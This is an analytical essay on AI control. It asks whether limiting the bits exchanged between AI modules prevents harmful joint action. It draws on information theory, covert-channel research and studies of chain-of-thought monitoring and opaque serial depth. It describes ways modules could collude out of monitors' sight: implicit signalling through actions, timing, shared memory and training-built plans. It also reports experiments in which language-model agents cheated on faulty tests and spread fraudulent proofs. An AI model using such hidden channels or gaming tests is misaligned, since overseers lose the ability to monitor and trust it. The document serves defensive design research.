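In 2023, Wentworth asked whether observing one bit can ever add more than one bit of optimization. Wentworth used yet another measure of optimization. An agent receives a random goal, observes something about its environment, and acts. Its bits of optimization are the bits of information the outcome provides about the goal. An agent that can reliably bring about whichever of 2ⁿ outcomes the goal specifies has n bits. Wentworth conjectured that observing k bits could add at most k bits of optimization.

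The conjecture is false, because 50 bits of observation can add a million bits of optimization. Suppose an agent can send a million-bit message, but only if it also enters a random 50-bit password. If the password is wrong, the receiver gets a 0. An agent that hasn't seen the password has a 1/2⁵⁰ chance of guessing it, about one in a quadrillion, so it gets about a billionth of a bit across per attempt on average. Once it observes the password, it can send the full million bits.

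One bit of information can add hundreds of bits of optimization. Suppose an agent sends a number of 1,001 binary digits, and a coin toss determines whether only even or only odd numbers get through. An agent that sees the coin can choose the last digit to match and use the other 1,000 freely. An agent that doesn't see it loses half of its messages and gets at most about 500 bits across on average. The discussion of Wentworth's question suggested that one bit can at most roughly double the total, apart from a small extra amount that matters when the agent starts from nothing. Fifty doublings multiply the total by 2⁵⁰, as the password does.

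It has also been hard to show that small links are unimportant in ordinary networks. *On the Capacity Advantage of a Single Bit* (2016) describes the open problem of whether removing a link of negligible capacity from a network of noiseless links can ever cause a sudden drop in how much the network can carry.

Touchette and Lloyd measure how certain the outcome is, while Wentworth measures how much choice the agent has among outcomes, so the password example doesn't contradict Touchette and Lloyd. An agent without the password can make the outcome certain by sending a message of zeros, since the receiver then gets a 0 either way. The password can't reduce the entropy further because it is already zero, but without the password the agent can't make the outcome anything else.

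If the password instead let the agent overwrite a million random bits, entering it would remove a million bits of entropy. The bound would still hold, because ΔH_blind allows any starting distribution, including one in which the password is always the same. A blind agent that always enters that password would also remove a million bits.

### Locks in the environment

One objection to the password example is that it is artificial. Locks open to a short code because somebody built them to, and most of the world does not work like that. One reply in the discussion was that knowing which catalyst makes ammonia from nitrogen in the air takes very little information but makes it possible to produce food and explosives on a huge scale. But this is knowledge of the laws of nature, which are the same everywhere, not of the current state of a particular system.

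Suppose a toy world is a row of about a million bits (2²⁰), and its laws are instructions of the form "if bits a and b are equal, swap bits c and d". Specifying a position takes 20 bits, so each instruction takes 80 bits, yet it moves only one bit to where an agent may want it. If a lock released 1,000 bits through instructions that followed no pattern, an agent would have to know 80,000 bits of instructions to use it. If the lock instead swapped one continuous block with another, about 90 bits would describe the mechanism.

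A short message can therefore have a large effect if the environment already contains a regular mechanism and the agent has already learned how it works. Offices are full of such mechanisms, including account passwords, approval codes and payment buttons. A model trained on a large part of everything ever written has learned what these are for, so the mail module would only have to send the missing code.

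### Guessing the transcript

There is still a firm limit on what a few bits can do, and it comes from the fact that the modules could have guessed them. Let q be the highest probability with which two modules can succeed at some joint task without exchanging any messages. If they exchange at most k bits in total, their probability of success p satisfies

p ≤ 2ᵏ × q.

The proof of this guessing lemma starts with any protocol that uses at most k bits and succeeds with probability p. The modules make all their random choices in advance, so each pair of inputs leads to one of at most 2ᵏ transcripts. Without a channel, the modules can jointly pick one of the possible transcripts at random before they see their inputs, and each can then act as though it had received the messages in it. With probability at least 1/2ᵏ, they pick the transcript that they would have produced with the channel, and so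 act exactly as they would have with it. They therefore succeed with probability at least p/2ᵏ, so q, the best they can do without a channel, must be at least that high.

The modules don't need shared randomness to make the guess, because at least one fixed guess does as well as the average. The argument works because only the transcript connects the modules. *The Exact Communication Threshold for Parallel Repetition* (2026) proves this for players who make private random choices, showing that, given the transcript, each player's behavior depends only on its own input.

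*Lower Bounds for Linear Operators* (2025) uses a similar trick, but with the most likely transcript instead of a random one. The players guess this transcript instead of exchanging t bits, and toss a coin for the answer if the guess is wrong. They answer a yes-or-no question correctly with probability at least (1 + 1/2ᵗ)/2. For 10 bits, this bound is about 50.05%, which is only slightly better than tossing a coin every time.

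The lemma involves the total number of bits but not the number of steps. The lemma also holds if the modules act on the world while they communicate, as long as q includes everything they could achieve through the world alone.

Ten bits can multiply the chance of success by at most 1,024, and fifty bits by at most 1.1 quadrillion. Whether this is a useful limit depends on q:

| Chance of success without messages | Highest chance with 10 bits | Highest chance with 50 bits |
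|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | No limit | No limit |
| 1 in a billion | About 1 in a million | No limit |
| 1 in 10²⁰ | About 1 in 10¹⁷ | About 1 in 89,000 |
| 1 in 2¹²⁸ (guessing a 128-bit key) | 1 in 2¹¹⁸ | 1 in 2⁷⁸ |

A factor of 2ᵏ is the tightest general limit on how much k bits can raise the chance of success. For example, if the mail module holds a random 50-bit password that the ordering module has to enter, sending those 50 bits raises the chance of success from 1/2⁵⁰ to 1.

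By Yudkowsky's measure, the intuition about small messages is correct. If the default is the best the modules could do without messages, k bits of messages add at most k bits of optimization toward any fixed target. But this measure reflects only how unlikely the target was, not how valuable it is, so guessing the password to a bank account counts the same as guessing an equally unlikely password to an empty folder.

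### When the lemma helps a designer

The lemma is most useful when the designer controls q. If only the mail module has ever had access to a random 128-bit key, the ordering module's chance of guessing it is 1/2¹²⁸, and 50 leaked bits hardly matter. If both modules learned the key in training, q is 1, and the lemma gives no protection. For an open-ended goal, such as gaining influence over a company, nobody knows how to calculate q.

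The lemma puts no useful limit on the harm a single signal can cause. If one 8-bit message is enough for the modules to succeed every time, q must be at least 1/256, and if one bit is enough, q must be at least 1/2. This happens when the modules already share a plan and need only a short signal to trigger it.

A designer also can't estimate q by cutting the channel and watching what happens. The lemma compares the modules with the best possible guessers, but real modules may wait until they don't have to guess. A hidden planner that would be caught in 255 of 256 attempts may never try, but it might act if an 8-bit message let it succeed every time.

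Even a small chance of success can be too much if the modules get many attempts. If q is one in a billion and the modules have 10 bits per attempt, their chance of success on each attempt is at most about one in a million. Modules that handle a million cases a day could succeed about once a day, if the cases are independent and failures don't harm them.

The lemma can make a task look much easier than it is. In the search for a supplier on both lists, suppose that each list has 2,000 of the 8,000 suppliers and that exactly one is on both. Without any communication, the ordering module could pick a supplier from its own list and have a 1 in 2,000 chance of being right. Once the modules can exchange 11 bits, the lemma no longer rules out certain success, since 2¹¹ is 2,048. Eleven bits are enough to name any supplier on one list, but neither module knows at the start which supplier is on both.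 The number of bits they need to find it reliably is proportional to the length of the lists.

### The small message criterion

Computer security analysts faced the same problem with covert channels, which are communication channels that exist in a system contrary to its design. Moskowitz and Kang (1994) argued in *Covert Channels* that long-run capacity, which analysts traditionally used to rate these channels, is not enough on its own.

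They describe a noiseless channel that gets slower with use. The first bit takes one clock tick, the next takes two, then four, then eight. The first n bits take 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the average rate falls toward zero and the capacity is zero. Yet the channel can carry a 4-bit message without error in 15 ticks. In another example, a channel delivers 100 bits perfectly in its first tick and only noise afterwards. Its capacity is also zero, but by the guessing lemma, those 100 bits could multiply the chance of joint success by up to 2¹⁰⁰.

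Moskowitz and Kang therefore proposed a small message criterion for use alongside capacity. It specifies what leak a system may tolerate by the message's length in bits, the time it takes to send, and the percentage fidelity with which it arrives. They did not set general thresholds, since these depend on what the system protects. For example, a 10-bit message may be harmless if it takes a week to send but serious if it takes a second.

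A noisy channel can multiply the chance of success by more than its capacity suggests. Suppose the mail module sends a 50-bit password through a channel that flips each bit with probability 0.1. If the ordering module enters the bits as they arrive, all 50 are correct about once in 194 attempts, which is more than 2⁴² times the chance of a blind guess. The capacity over these 50 uses is only about 27 bits, so a designer relying on it might expect a factor of no more than 2²⁷. The lemma allows the larger factor because it counts all 50 bits, including the wrong ones. Relying on capacity errs on the safe side in control problems, but here it makes the channel look safer than it is.

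Reducing fidelity also disrupts ordinary work. In another of Moskowitz and Kang's examples, a database accepts an update only if every user with a higher security clearance agrees, and one of them can leak a bit by choosing whether to veto. Random vetoes would hide the signal, but they would also block honest updates. By their formula, if 15 participants each veto at random 10% of the time, an honest update needs about five attempts on average, and at 30% it needs about 210.

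### The verdict on premise 4

Premise 4, that R bits per step are too few for harmful joint optimization, does not hold in general. Like capacity, R is a rate, so a low R does not prevent harm that requires only a short message. At 8 bits per step, one module can send another a 50-bit password in seven steps.

The premise can hold for some kinds of harm. One is harm that requires steady control of an unstable system, under the conditions of the data-rate theorem. Another is harm that the modules would have only a tiny chance of achieving without messages, if the total number of bits they can send is too small to make up for that. To rely on the second case, a designer has to know that chance and use the lemma to set a limit on total bits. Suppose only one module has a 128-bit key. If a channel that carries 8 bits per step closes after five steps, the other module has at most a 1 in 2⁸⁸ chance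 of guessing the key, but sixteen steps are enough to send all of it.

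## Coordination outside the measured channel

According to premise 2, the information that two modules need for a joint goal can pass between them only through the stated channel. The lower bounds in the previous sections count every bit that crosses from one module to the other, so they can't serve as a guarantee if the designer has overlooked a path. Some coordination doesn't need a path at all, because training established it before the first step.

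### Plans that need no messages

Suppose training has left the ordering module with a tendency to buy from supplier 17, and the mail module with a tendency to delete complaints about that supplier. Together, these tendencies make a working fraud without the modules exchanging any bits, although the first alone would soon attract attention and the second alone would achieve nothing.

Modules with identical weights can coordinate more closely outside the measured channel, because each can work out what the other would do with a given input by computing what it would do itself. If they also share random bits, they can change plans together, for example by moving to the same new supplier every week. They can also wait for a cue that both see, such as a date or a price in the news. Drexler pointed out that copies without a shared clock can't easily time their actions, but two modules that read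 dated emails have a rough shared clock.

Without messages, the two modules can't jointly respond to a fact that only one of them observes. The ordering module's action depends only on its own input and the shared random bits, so if these are independent of what the mail module has seen, the action is too. When only the mail module knows which of 8,000 equally likely suppliers will pay a bribe, the ordering module has a 1 in 8,000 chance of picking the right one, however the designers trained the pair.

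*Coordination Capacity* (2009) covers such cases by defining coordination in terms of how often each combination of actions occurs over many steps. Some of these actions are random events that the modules don't control. Prior agreement can produce many combinations of the modules' own actions, but it can't make one module's actions follow a random event that only the other detects.

### What passes between modules in training

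A shared plan can come from training even when the run-time channel is narrow. Engineers usually train connected modules by backpropagation, which works backwards from the error in the final output to calculate how a small change in each number inside the network would have changed that error. This produces a slope, or gradient, for every number in the message between the modules. Training then adjusts the mail module's weights so that its next message will suit the ordering module better, and adjusts the ordering module's weights to suit the messages it receives.

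If the message consists of eight values rounded to 0 or 1, a small change before rounding usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the true slope is zero. A common solution is to ignore the rounding when passing slopes back during training. The forward message has 8 bits, but the eight slopes, stored as 16-bit numbers, take up 128. Over a million training examples, up to 128 million bits cross the boundary backward, and the run-time limit does not cover that direction. Much of this is repetitive, but it can easily be enough to give both modules a common code, such as a shared list of 256 plans that a module can pick from with one 8-bit message.

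Blocking the gradient at the boundary makes this fitting slower and cruder but doesn't prevent it. If both modules receive the same score, each can still learn by trial and error which habits work well with the other's. Fitting also happens if engineers freeze one module and train the other against it.

### Witsenhausen's counterexample

Modules can also respond to each other's private information without exchanging messages if one changes something that the other observes. In 1968 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen described a small problem in which this helps. *Implicit and explicit communication in decentralized control* (Grover and Sahai, 2010) treats that problem as the basic example of communication through a controlled system.

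Let x₀ be the amount by which a warehouse's stock differs from its target. The first controller measures x₀ exactly and can adjust the stock by u, which adds k²u² to a penalty the two controllers share. The second controller measures the adjusted stock with random noise and can make any correction without penalty. The shared penalty also includes the square of the difference that remains at the end. In similar problems with a single controller, the best action is always proportional to the controller's estimate of the state. Witsenhausen proved that this is no longer true when two controllers have different information.

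For example, let x₀ follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 5, let the noise have a standard deviation of 1, and let k² be 0.04. These are the average costs:

| What the first controller does | Cost of its adjustment | Cost of the remaining error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Removes the whole difference | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Moves the stock to the nearest multiple of 7 | 0.163 | 0.023 | 0.186 |
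| Moves it to the nearest multiple of 3.5 and sends one bit | 0.041 | 0.023 | 0.064 |

The best proportional rule gives a loss of 0.960, hardly less than doing nothing. Moving the stock to a multiple of 7 gives a much lower loss because only these values are then possible, so the second controller can pick the one nearest to its noisy reading. It is wrong about once in 2,150 attempts. The first controller in effect encodes a message of only about 1.7 bits in the stock, whereas a noisy reading of the untouched stock would carry 2.35 bits about its level. The improvement comes from making the stock level easy to read, which a count of bits alone would not show.

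The last row adds a narrow channel of the kind Grover and Sahai study. The bit indicates whether the stock is at an odd or an even multiple of 3.5. The values that fit the bit are again 7 apart, so the second controller can distinguish them as reliably as before, even though the first controller has made smaller adjustments. Each further bit doubles the distance again. An auditor who read only the bit would learn almost nothing about the stock, because the bit is useful only together with the noisy reading.

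Grover and Sahai also cite Ho and Chang's result that controllers gain nothing by signalling through the system if they share a perfect link with unlimited capacity that is faster than the system. A narrow channel doesn't meet this condition, so signalling through the environment can become useful. Ordinary training to reduce loss would then reward such signalling, even if neither module had a hidden goal.

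### A game with no channel except the players' actions

The first controller in Witsenhausen's problem must make an adjustment to send its signal. In a game by Olivier Gossner, Penélope Hernández and Abraham Neyman, an informed player signals by making deliberate mistakes. The three studied the game in *Online Matching Pennies* (2003) and developed the general theory in *Optimal Use of Communication Resources* (2006).

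A fair coin is tossed repeatedly, and just before each toss Alice and Bob both announce a guess. They win the step if both guesses match the coin. Alice knows the whole sequence of tosses in advance, while Bob sees only the past guesses and tosses. They can agree on a strategy before Alice learns the sequence, but afterwards they can communicate only through their guesses.

If Alice always guesses correctly, her guesses tell Bob nothing about later tosses, and they win half the time. *Online Matching Coins* (Finch, 2014) describes a simple way to do better. Alice and Bob divide the tosses into blocks of three, and Alice uses one guess in each block to tell Bob which side will come up more often in the next block. Bob then guesses that side for all three tosses in the next block.

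In three quarters of all blocks, one toss differs from the other two. Bob will get that toss wrong anyway, so Alice can use her guess there as the signal at no loss, and they win two steps out of three. Bob sees the tosses afterwards, so he can find the signal. If all three tosses are the same, Alice has to give up one correct guess unless the signal matches the coin, so they win two or three steps with equal probability. The overall share of steps won is 3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 5/6, or about 0.708.

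The best possible share follows from an entropy condition. Let X be the coin, A Alice's guess and B Bob's guess. The condition, which Wittur (2018), in *Optimal Use of Communication Resources with Markovian Payoff Functions*, restates from the 2006 paper, is

H(X, A | B) ≥ H(X).

The left side is the uncertainty that remains about the coin and Alice's guess, given only Bob's guess. The right side is 1 bit, because the coin is fair.

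Cuff and Zhao (2011), in *Coordination using Implicit Communication*, give a short proof that every strategy must satisfy this. A sequence of n tosses contains n bits of uncertainty, and Alice's guesses add none because the tosses determine them. For somebody who knows the full history, each step therefore adds an average of 1 bit of uncertainty about the coin and Alice's guess. Bob's guess depends only on that history, so somebody who knows only his guess is at least as uncertain, and the left side must average at least 1 bit.

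Let p be the share of steps they win. Once Bob's guess is fixed, there are four combinations of coin and Alice's guess, and only one of them wins. To make p as large as the condition allows, the players should spread the remaining probability evenly over the three losing combinations, since this gives the most uncertainty for a given p. The condition becomes

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) + (1 − p) log₂ 3 ≥ 1.

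At p = 0.8107, the left side is almost exactly 1. Finch gives the same equation in natural logarithms, with the solution 0.81071. Cuff and Zhao give the optimum as .82, but the left side is only 0.965 bits there, so their figure seems to be a slip. Gossner and colleagues also proved that players can come as close as they like to any frequencies that satisfy the condition, so 0.8107 is a limit they can approach.

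In 1,000 steps at the optimum, both players are right about 811 times. Only Alice is right in about 63 steps, only Bob in another 63, and neither in the last 63. Subtracting H(X | B) from both sides of the condition gives the form that Cuff and Zhao use:

H(A | X, B) ≥ I(X; B).

The left side is the amount of information Alice can send through the part of her guesses that the coin and Bob's guess don't determine. The right side is the amount of information Bob uses about the coin. At the optimum, both are about 0.453 bits per step, so Alice sends Bob about 453 bits over 1,000 steps, although their stated channel has zero bandwidth.

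Hiding the tosses from Bob would not help a designer. Cuff and Zhao proved that the best score stays the same if Bob sees only Alice's past guesses, although the players need a different code. But Alice must know the tosses in advance. If she learned each one only as she guessed, Bob could learn nothing about the next toss from her past guesses, and he would be right half the time.

Signalling also leaves a trace, because Alice is wrong in about one step out of eight although she could always be right. A monitor that knew what Alice knew would notice this, but one that saw only an 87% success rate might take her for a good, though imperfect, forecaster. The trace can disappear if some of a module's actions don't affect the result. In one of Wittur's variants, the informed player's actions have no effect on the score, and the most this player can send is the logarithm of the number of available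 actions. For example, a module that can do its job in sixteen equally good ways can send 4 bits through its choice among them.

### Cheating among coding agents

The players in these games agree on a code beforehand. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) tested what happens when language-model agents see one another's work and nobody has given them a code. It reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of which used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

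Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed that test. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it wrote such code and passed the faulty test. In the team experiments, agents could open a file with the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. Most versions labeled each submission as accepted or rejected, depending on whether it passed the visible tests. Some teams could also chat.

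| What agents could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| At least one accepted cheat by a teammate | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected all but 1 of 172 | 34% |
| Unlabeled work by six neighbors, at least one of whom cheated | 44% |
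| Unlabeled work by six neighbors, none of whom cheated | 2% |

The last two rows come from 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. They are weaker evidence than the rest because Vaid did not choose which of the other agents would have a cheating neighbor. In most of the other experiments, Vaid planted the record and changed one feature at a time.

With gpt-4.1, 9% of agents cheated when the record contained no accepted cheat, and 86% cheated when it contained one. The rise was smaller with gpt-5.6-terra, from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

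Agents could learn from the file both how to pass the test and that the system accepts such code. Knowing that the system accepts it was often enough for them to cheat. Of 68 single agents who saw no other work but read a sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, 30 cheated. Of 68 agents with an empty team record and no such sentence, 4 cheated. Seeing the method mattered too, because many agents copied a cheat even when the record labeled it as rejected. Vaid also looked for a sense of permission inside a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B. The accepted label seemed to strengthen it, but the uncertainty ranges overlap.

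This is better evidence for a disposition triggered by a small signal than for coordination. Each agent could pass its own test by cheating, whatever the others did, and no agents divided a plan between them. The networks didn't form a lasting plan either, and all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. However, agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated more on a new problem within the same conversation, 70% against 32%. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

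The experiment also did not test a narrow channel, because a file of code holds thousands of bits. The acceptance sentence is closer to a narrow channel, since its presence or absence is a single bit. Cheating rose more than sevenfold when the sentence was present, whereas under the guessing lemma one bit can at most double the chance of success. The rise is consistent with the lemma because the lemma's baseline is the best the agents could do without the bit, and these agents could have cheated without the sentence.

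The cause is similarly uncertain in reports of real incidents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a 2026 case in which agents shared a message board. It notes that the agents would probably not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have spread cheating mostly among agents that were already inclined to it.

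### Timing, silence and shared memory

A limit of R bits per message covers only the message's content, but a receiver may also notice when the message arrives. If a module can choose any one of 1,000 steps to send a single message, its choice can carry almost 10 bits in addition to the content. Cuff and Zhao mention two stock-trading systems that could collude through the timing of their trades, and ask how much the systems could communicate without hurting their profits.

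Silence adds the most information when messages are short. A module that may send a 0, a 1 or nothing has three options, which can carry 1.58 bits instead of 1. With 8-bit messages, silence raises the number of options from 256 to 257, which adds less than a hundredth of a bit.

Shared memory can carry much more than either. If one module can rewrite a one-megabyte file and the other can read it, the file can carry 8 million bits per step, a million times as many as an 8-bit channel. Databases, work queues and a language model's stored intermediate results can all serve as such a file, even if nobody intended them as channels. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, a research platform automatically put every accepted proof into a common library. One agent had found a way to make unproven conjectures trivially true, and others that browsed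 the library for good technique found fraudulent proofs.

### Which paths a designer can close

Several of these paths are faults in the accounting that a designer can correct. A designer can give each module its own storage, or count every bit that one module can write and another can read. Requiring each module to send exactly one message per step prevents signaling by silence, and a fixed schedule removes much of the information that timing can carry. Separate random seeds remove shared randomness. Engineers can also train the modules separately, on different data and for different scores, to limit how much they adapt to each other. The modules may then work together less well, but they can still do their jobs.

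General knowledge is harder to separate. A mail module and an ordering module both need to understand suppliers, invoices and deadlines to do their work, so they can recognize many of the same cues and may make the same obvious choices. Limiting the bits they exchange doesn't prevent this coordination, because it requires no messages. But without messages, they can't coordinate on information that only one of them has seen.

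The shared environment is the other path that a designer can't fully close. The ordering module has to read the stock levels, and the mail module affects them whenever it answers a customer. A designer can still set an upper limit on this path, because an observation can't carry more information than the number of bits in it. If the ordering module reads the stock of 8,000 products once a day as 10-bit numbers, the limit is 80,000 bits a day. The mail module probably controls only a small part of that, but proving it would require a good model of customers and deliveries.

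Coarser observations lower the limit. The ordering module could receive one bit per product, indicating whether the stock has fallen below the reorder level, for a total of 8,000 bits a day. Adding noise is less reliable, because Witsenhausen's first controller can overcome it by moving the stock to values that are easy to tell apart. To bring the limit to zero, the designer would have to hide the stock from the ordering module altogether, and the module could then no longer determine what to order.

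## Bandwidth and performance in trained AI systems

Most of today's language models already contain a narrow channel, which is the text they write. A model writes one token at a time, choosing each in a forward pass, which is one run through all its layers. It then reads the new token together with the earlier ones in the next pass. Many models write pages of reasoning this way before they answer. AI companies monitor this chain of thought for signs of unauthorized plans, so it matters how much information can pass from one step to the next outside the text.

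A token from a vocabulary of V entries carries at most log₂ V bits. Inside the network, each layer hands the next one a vector of activations, the numbers it has computed for a token. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give both sizes for Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, describe a test model with 91 billion weights. At 16 bits per number, the widths are as follows:

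| Model | Vocabulary | Bits in a token | Numbers in a vector | Bits in a vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 262,144 | 18 | 1,152 | 18,432 |
| Test model | 151,936 | 17.2 | 2,048 | 32,768 |

In Gemma, one vector can store as many bits as 1,024 tokens, though a trained network may use much less of that capacity.

### What the token limit restrains

Besides the token, a transformer carries information from one pass to the next in a cache. When it reads a new token, each layer looks up the results it stored there for earlier tokens. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, and each stores at least two vectors of 256 numbers per token, at 16 bits per number. That makes at least 26 × 2 × 256 × 16 = 212,992 bits per token, nearly 12,000 times as many as the token itself holds.

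The model could recompute all these numbers from the text so far, so they add no information to it in the information-theoretic sense. But they are the results of computation the model has already done, and a monitor that reads only the text has no access to them.

Cached results can move forward to later tokens but not back down the network, because each layer reads only what the layers below it produced for earlier tokens. A result that has reached the top layer can therefore affect the bottom layer of a later pass only through the token the model chose. A chain of reasoning with more consecutive steps than the 26 layers can perform has to go through the text at some point. The 18-bit limit thus constrains long chains in which each step depends on the one before, but it has little effect on the total flow of information.

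### Opaque serial depth

Counting layers gives only a rough idea of how long a hidden chain can be, because some layers perform more sequential operations than others. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind define a more precise measure called opaque serial depth. They treat the model's computation as a circuit of simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and mark the points whose content people can read, such as tokens. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path that passes no readable point along the way, in the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. Extra operations that run in parallel don't add to it. For example, adding up 1,152 numbers takes 11 levels, because each level can add them in pairs, halving how many remain.

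The definition limits the size of the circuit because otherwise a giant table of all possible answers would make any function look shallow. Nobody has a practical way to find the shallowest circuit for a real model, but any correct circuit gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. The bounds range from 4,490 for Gemma 3 1B to 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 to the bound for Gemma 3 1B.

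The measure is relevant to hidden planning. Under widely believed conjectures, low-depth circuits can't solve certain planning problems that a computer can solve in a reasonable number of consecutive steps. A model should therefore struggle to do much planning in a single pass, without writing down intermediate results.

Other designs remove this obstacle. In the table, L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens and D the number of activations in a vector.

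| Design | How opaque serial depth grows |
|---|---|
| Transformer that reasons in readable tokens | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent layers, which pass a hidden state from token to token | (L + T) × log D |
| Latent chain of thought, which feeds the last vector back in as the next input | L × (log T + log D) for each reasoning step |
| Memory of stored activations that the model can read and rewrite | No limit set by L, T and D |

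If a model reasons for 1,000 steps in vectors, its opaque serial depth is 1,000 times that of a single pass.

Absolute depths depend on what counts as one operation. Sheffield and colleagues allow any function of two 32-bit values, and their bound for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote a program that calculates depths automatically, and it gives 5,728 for the same model. Depths are therefore comparable only if they come from the same method.

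### A wide channel that people can mostly read

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block in up to 48 steps. Between steps, DiffusionGemma passes on its current tokens and one vector for each position, which blends the tokens the model is considering there, weighted by their probabilities.

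| Model | Bound on opaque serial depth | Relative to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B, the matching ordinary model | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if people can't read its intermediate states | 608,016 | 28.6 |
| DiffusionGemma, if they can | 23,571 | 1.1 |

The highest figure is a worst case. DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 steps, which would make the depth about a third as large.

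Engels and colleagues tested which row applies by rebuilding each vector from only the eight most likely tokens at its position. The model did as well as before on coding, mathematics and science benchmarks. Its performance also didn't drop when they kept only tokens with a probability of at least 3%, most of which were guesses at the final text at or near that position. The eight-token version was harder to read because, once the model is almost certain of one token, the other seven are fairly arbitrary.

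Even the reduced channel is wide. If the vocabulary is as large as Gemma 3's, naming eight tokens takes 144 bits. A block has 256 positions, so each step passes on about 37,000 bits, not counting the probabilities. That is twice as many as in an activation vector in Gemma 3 1B. The depth in the last row is low because people can translate most of the channel's contents into words, not because the channel is narrow.

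Engels and colleagues also found that monitors could learn about as much from DiffusionGemma's output as from Gemma 4's. They warn that this result depends on how Google trained the model. Heavy training on outcomes alone might produce intermediate vectors that nobody can translate. Reading the intermediate states also doesn't fully explain the reasoning, because later tokens in a block can influence earlier ones.

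### Defining the bottleneck by bits alone

Sheffield and colleagues considered defining a bottleneck as any point where a model outputs only a few bits at a time, whether or not the output is readable. This definition would be simple to check, and it is close to the rule that a designer of narrow-channel modules would like to use.

A limit on how many bits each pass can output has a loophole. Suppose one pass computes an 18,432-bit vector and saves it in the cache. Each of the next 1,024 passes only copies 18 of those bits into a token, and a later pass reads the tokens and recovers the whole vector. No pass outputs more than 18 bits, but the system works like one that transmits full vectors because the bits accumulate over many passes.

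They suggest two rules that might close the loophole. One caps the total bits sent through the bottlenecks at a fixed fraction of the FLOPs (single arithmetic operations) in the whole run. A model with a billion weights performs roughly two billion FLOPs per pass, so Gemma 3 1B normally outputs one bit per 110 million FLOPs. With the trick, it would output one bit per 110,000 or so. A cap between these two rates would block the trick, but it must be loose enough to allow small models, which perform fewer FLOPs per token.

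The other rule limits the FLOPs used for any token to a fixed multiple of the average per token. In the example, one pass does nearly all the computation for about a thousand tokens, so it uses about a thousand times the average. Some legitimate uses, such as controlling a robot in real time, may need exemptions from either rule.

The same loophole exists in the four-premise argument. The mail module can work out a plan in one step and spend the next thousand steps sending it, 8 bits at a time. Under a cap on bits per FLOP, those idle steps would not let the module send more, although it could still raise its limit by doing pointless calculations.

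Sheffield and colleagues chose a different definition, mainly because a few bits can be as opaque as many. Engineers can train a model to reason in new tokens that have no meaning in any human language, and a rule based only on bits would treat these tokens like English words. Still, they note that such a rule might cover the designs companies are most likely to adopt, because latent vectors may start to outperform text at a smaller training scale than invented tokens do.

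Under the preferred definition, a token counts as a bottleneck only if its meaning originally comes from training on material that people can understand. Engineers may not add new tokens, retrain the model to use existing tokens as a different kind of data, or pass gradients back through the tokens. Ordinary training by trial and error is allowed, even if the text gradually becomes garbled.

The two definitions give different results for the mail and ordering modules. If the modules develop their own 8-bit code during joint training, every message is a bottleneck under the bits-only rule, so the opaque depth never exceeds that of one module's turn. Under the preferred definition, no message is a bottleneck, and the opaque depth grows with each exchange. After 1,000 exchanges, it could be about 1,000 times as large. Messages between agents in ordinary language would not add to it.

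A strict limit might even encourage private codes. English text is partly predictable, so a token rarely carries all of the 18 bits it can hold. A model that may output only a few tokens gains from packing more information into each, and the result may look less like English. Sheffield and colleagues call this argument plausible in theory but aren't sure that it outweighs the opposite argument, that a model may produce text people can't follow if it outputs thousands of tokens at once.

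### Latent reasoning in the newest models

Companies publish few details about how their strongest models work. Kahn (2026) reported in the *Fortune* article *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra. A model with this design, also called a looped transformer, runs some of its layers several times before it outputs a token. If it repeats the whole pass k times, its opaque serial depth grows by a factor of k.

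Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues replied that the company had limited the looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible. Sheffield and colleagues quote a statement that the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026), written six days after Kahn's article, still refers to rumors about the architecture.

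OpenAI's earlier models may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, so Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. That increase is small compared with the factor of 1,000 from a long latent chain of thought. Astra's chain of thought is also substantially harder to monitor than its predecessors', but it is unclear whether the added depth is the cause. Several critics Kahn interviewed were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

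Looping would be a much bigger change if the loops shared a cache, because the first loop for a new token could then read what the last loop produced for the previous one. Results could move back down the network without going through the text, so the depth of computation would grow with every token.

Among models with public weights, Kimi-K3 has a greater opaque serial depth than ordinary transformers of its size, because some of its layers pass a hidden state along the text. Sheffield and colleagues find this somewhat concerning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also has a high figure, but they consider it an error of the measure, because about 12,200 levels of its depth come from a procedure that repeatedly rescales 16 numbers. This procedure has no learned parameters, so hidden planning could hardly take place in it.

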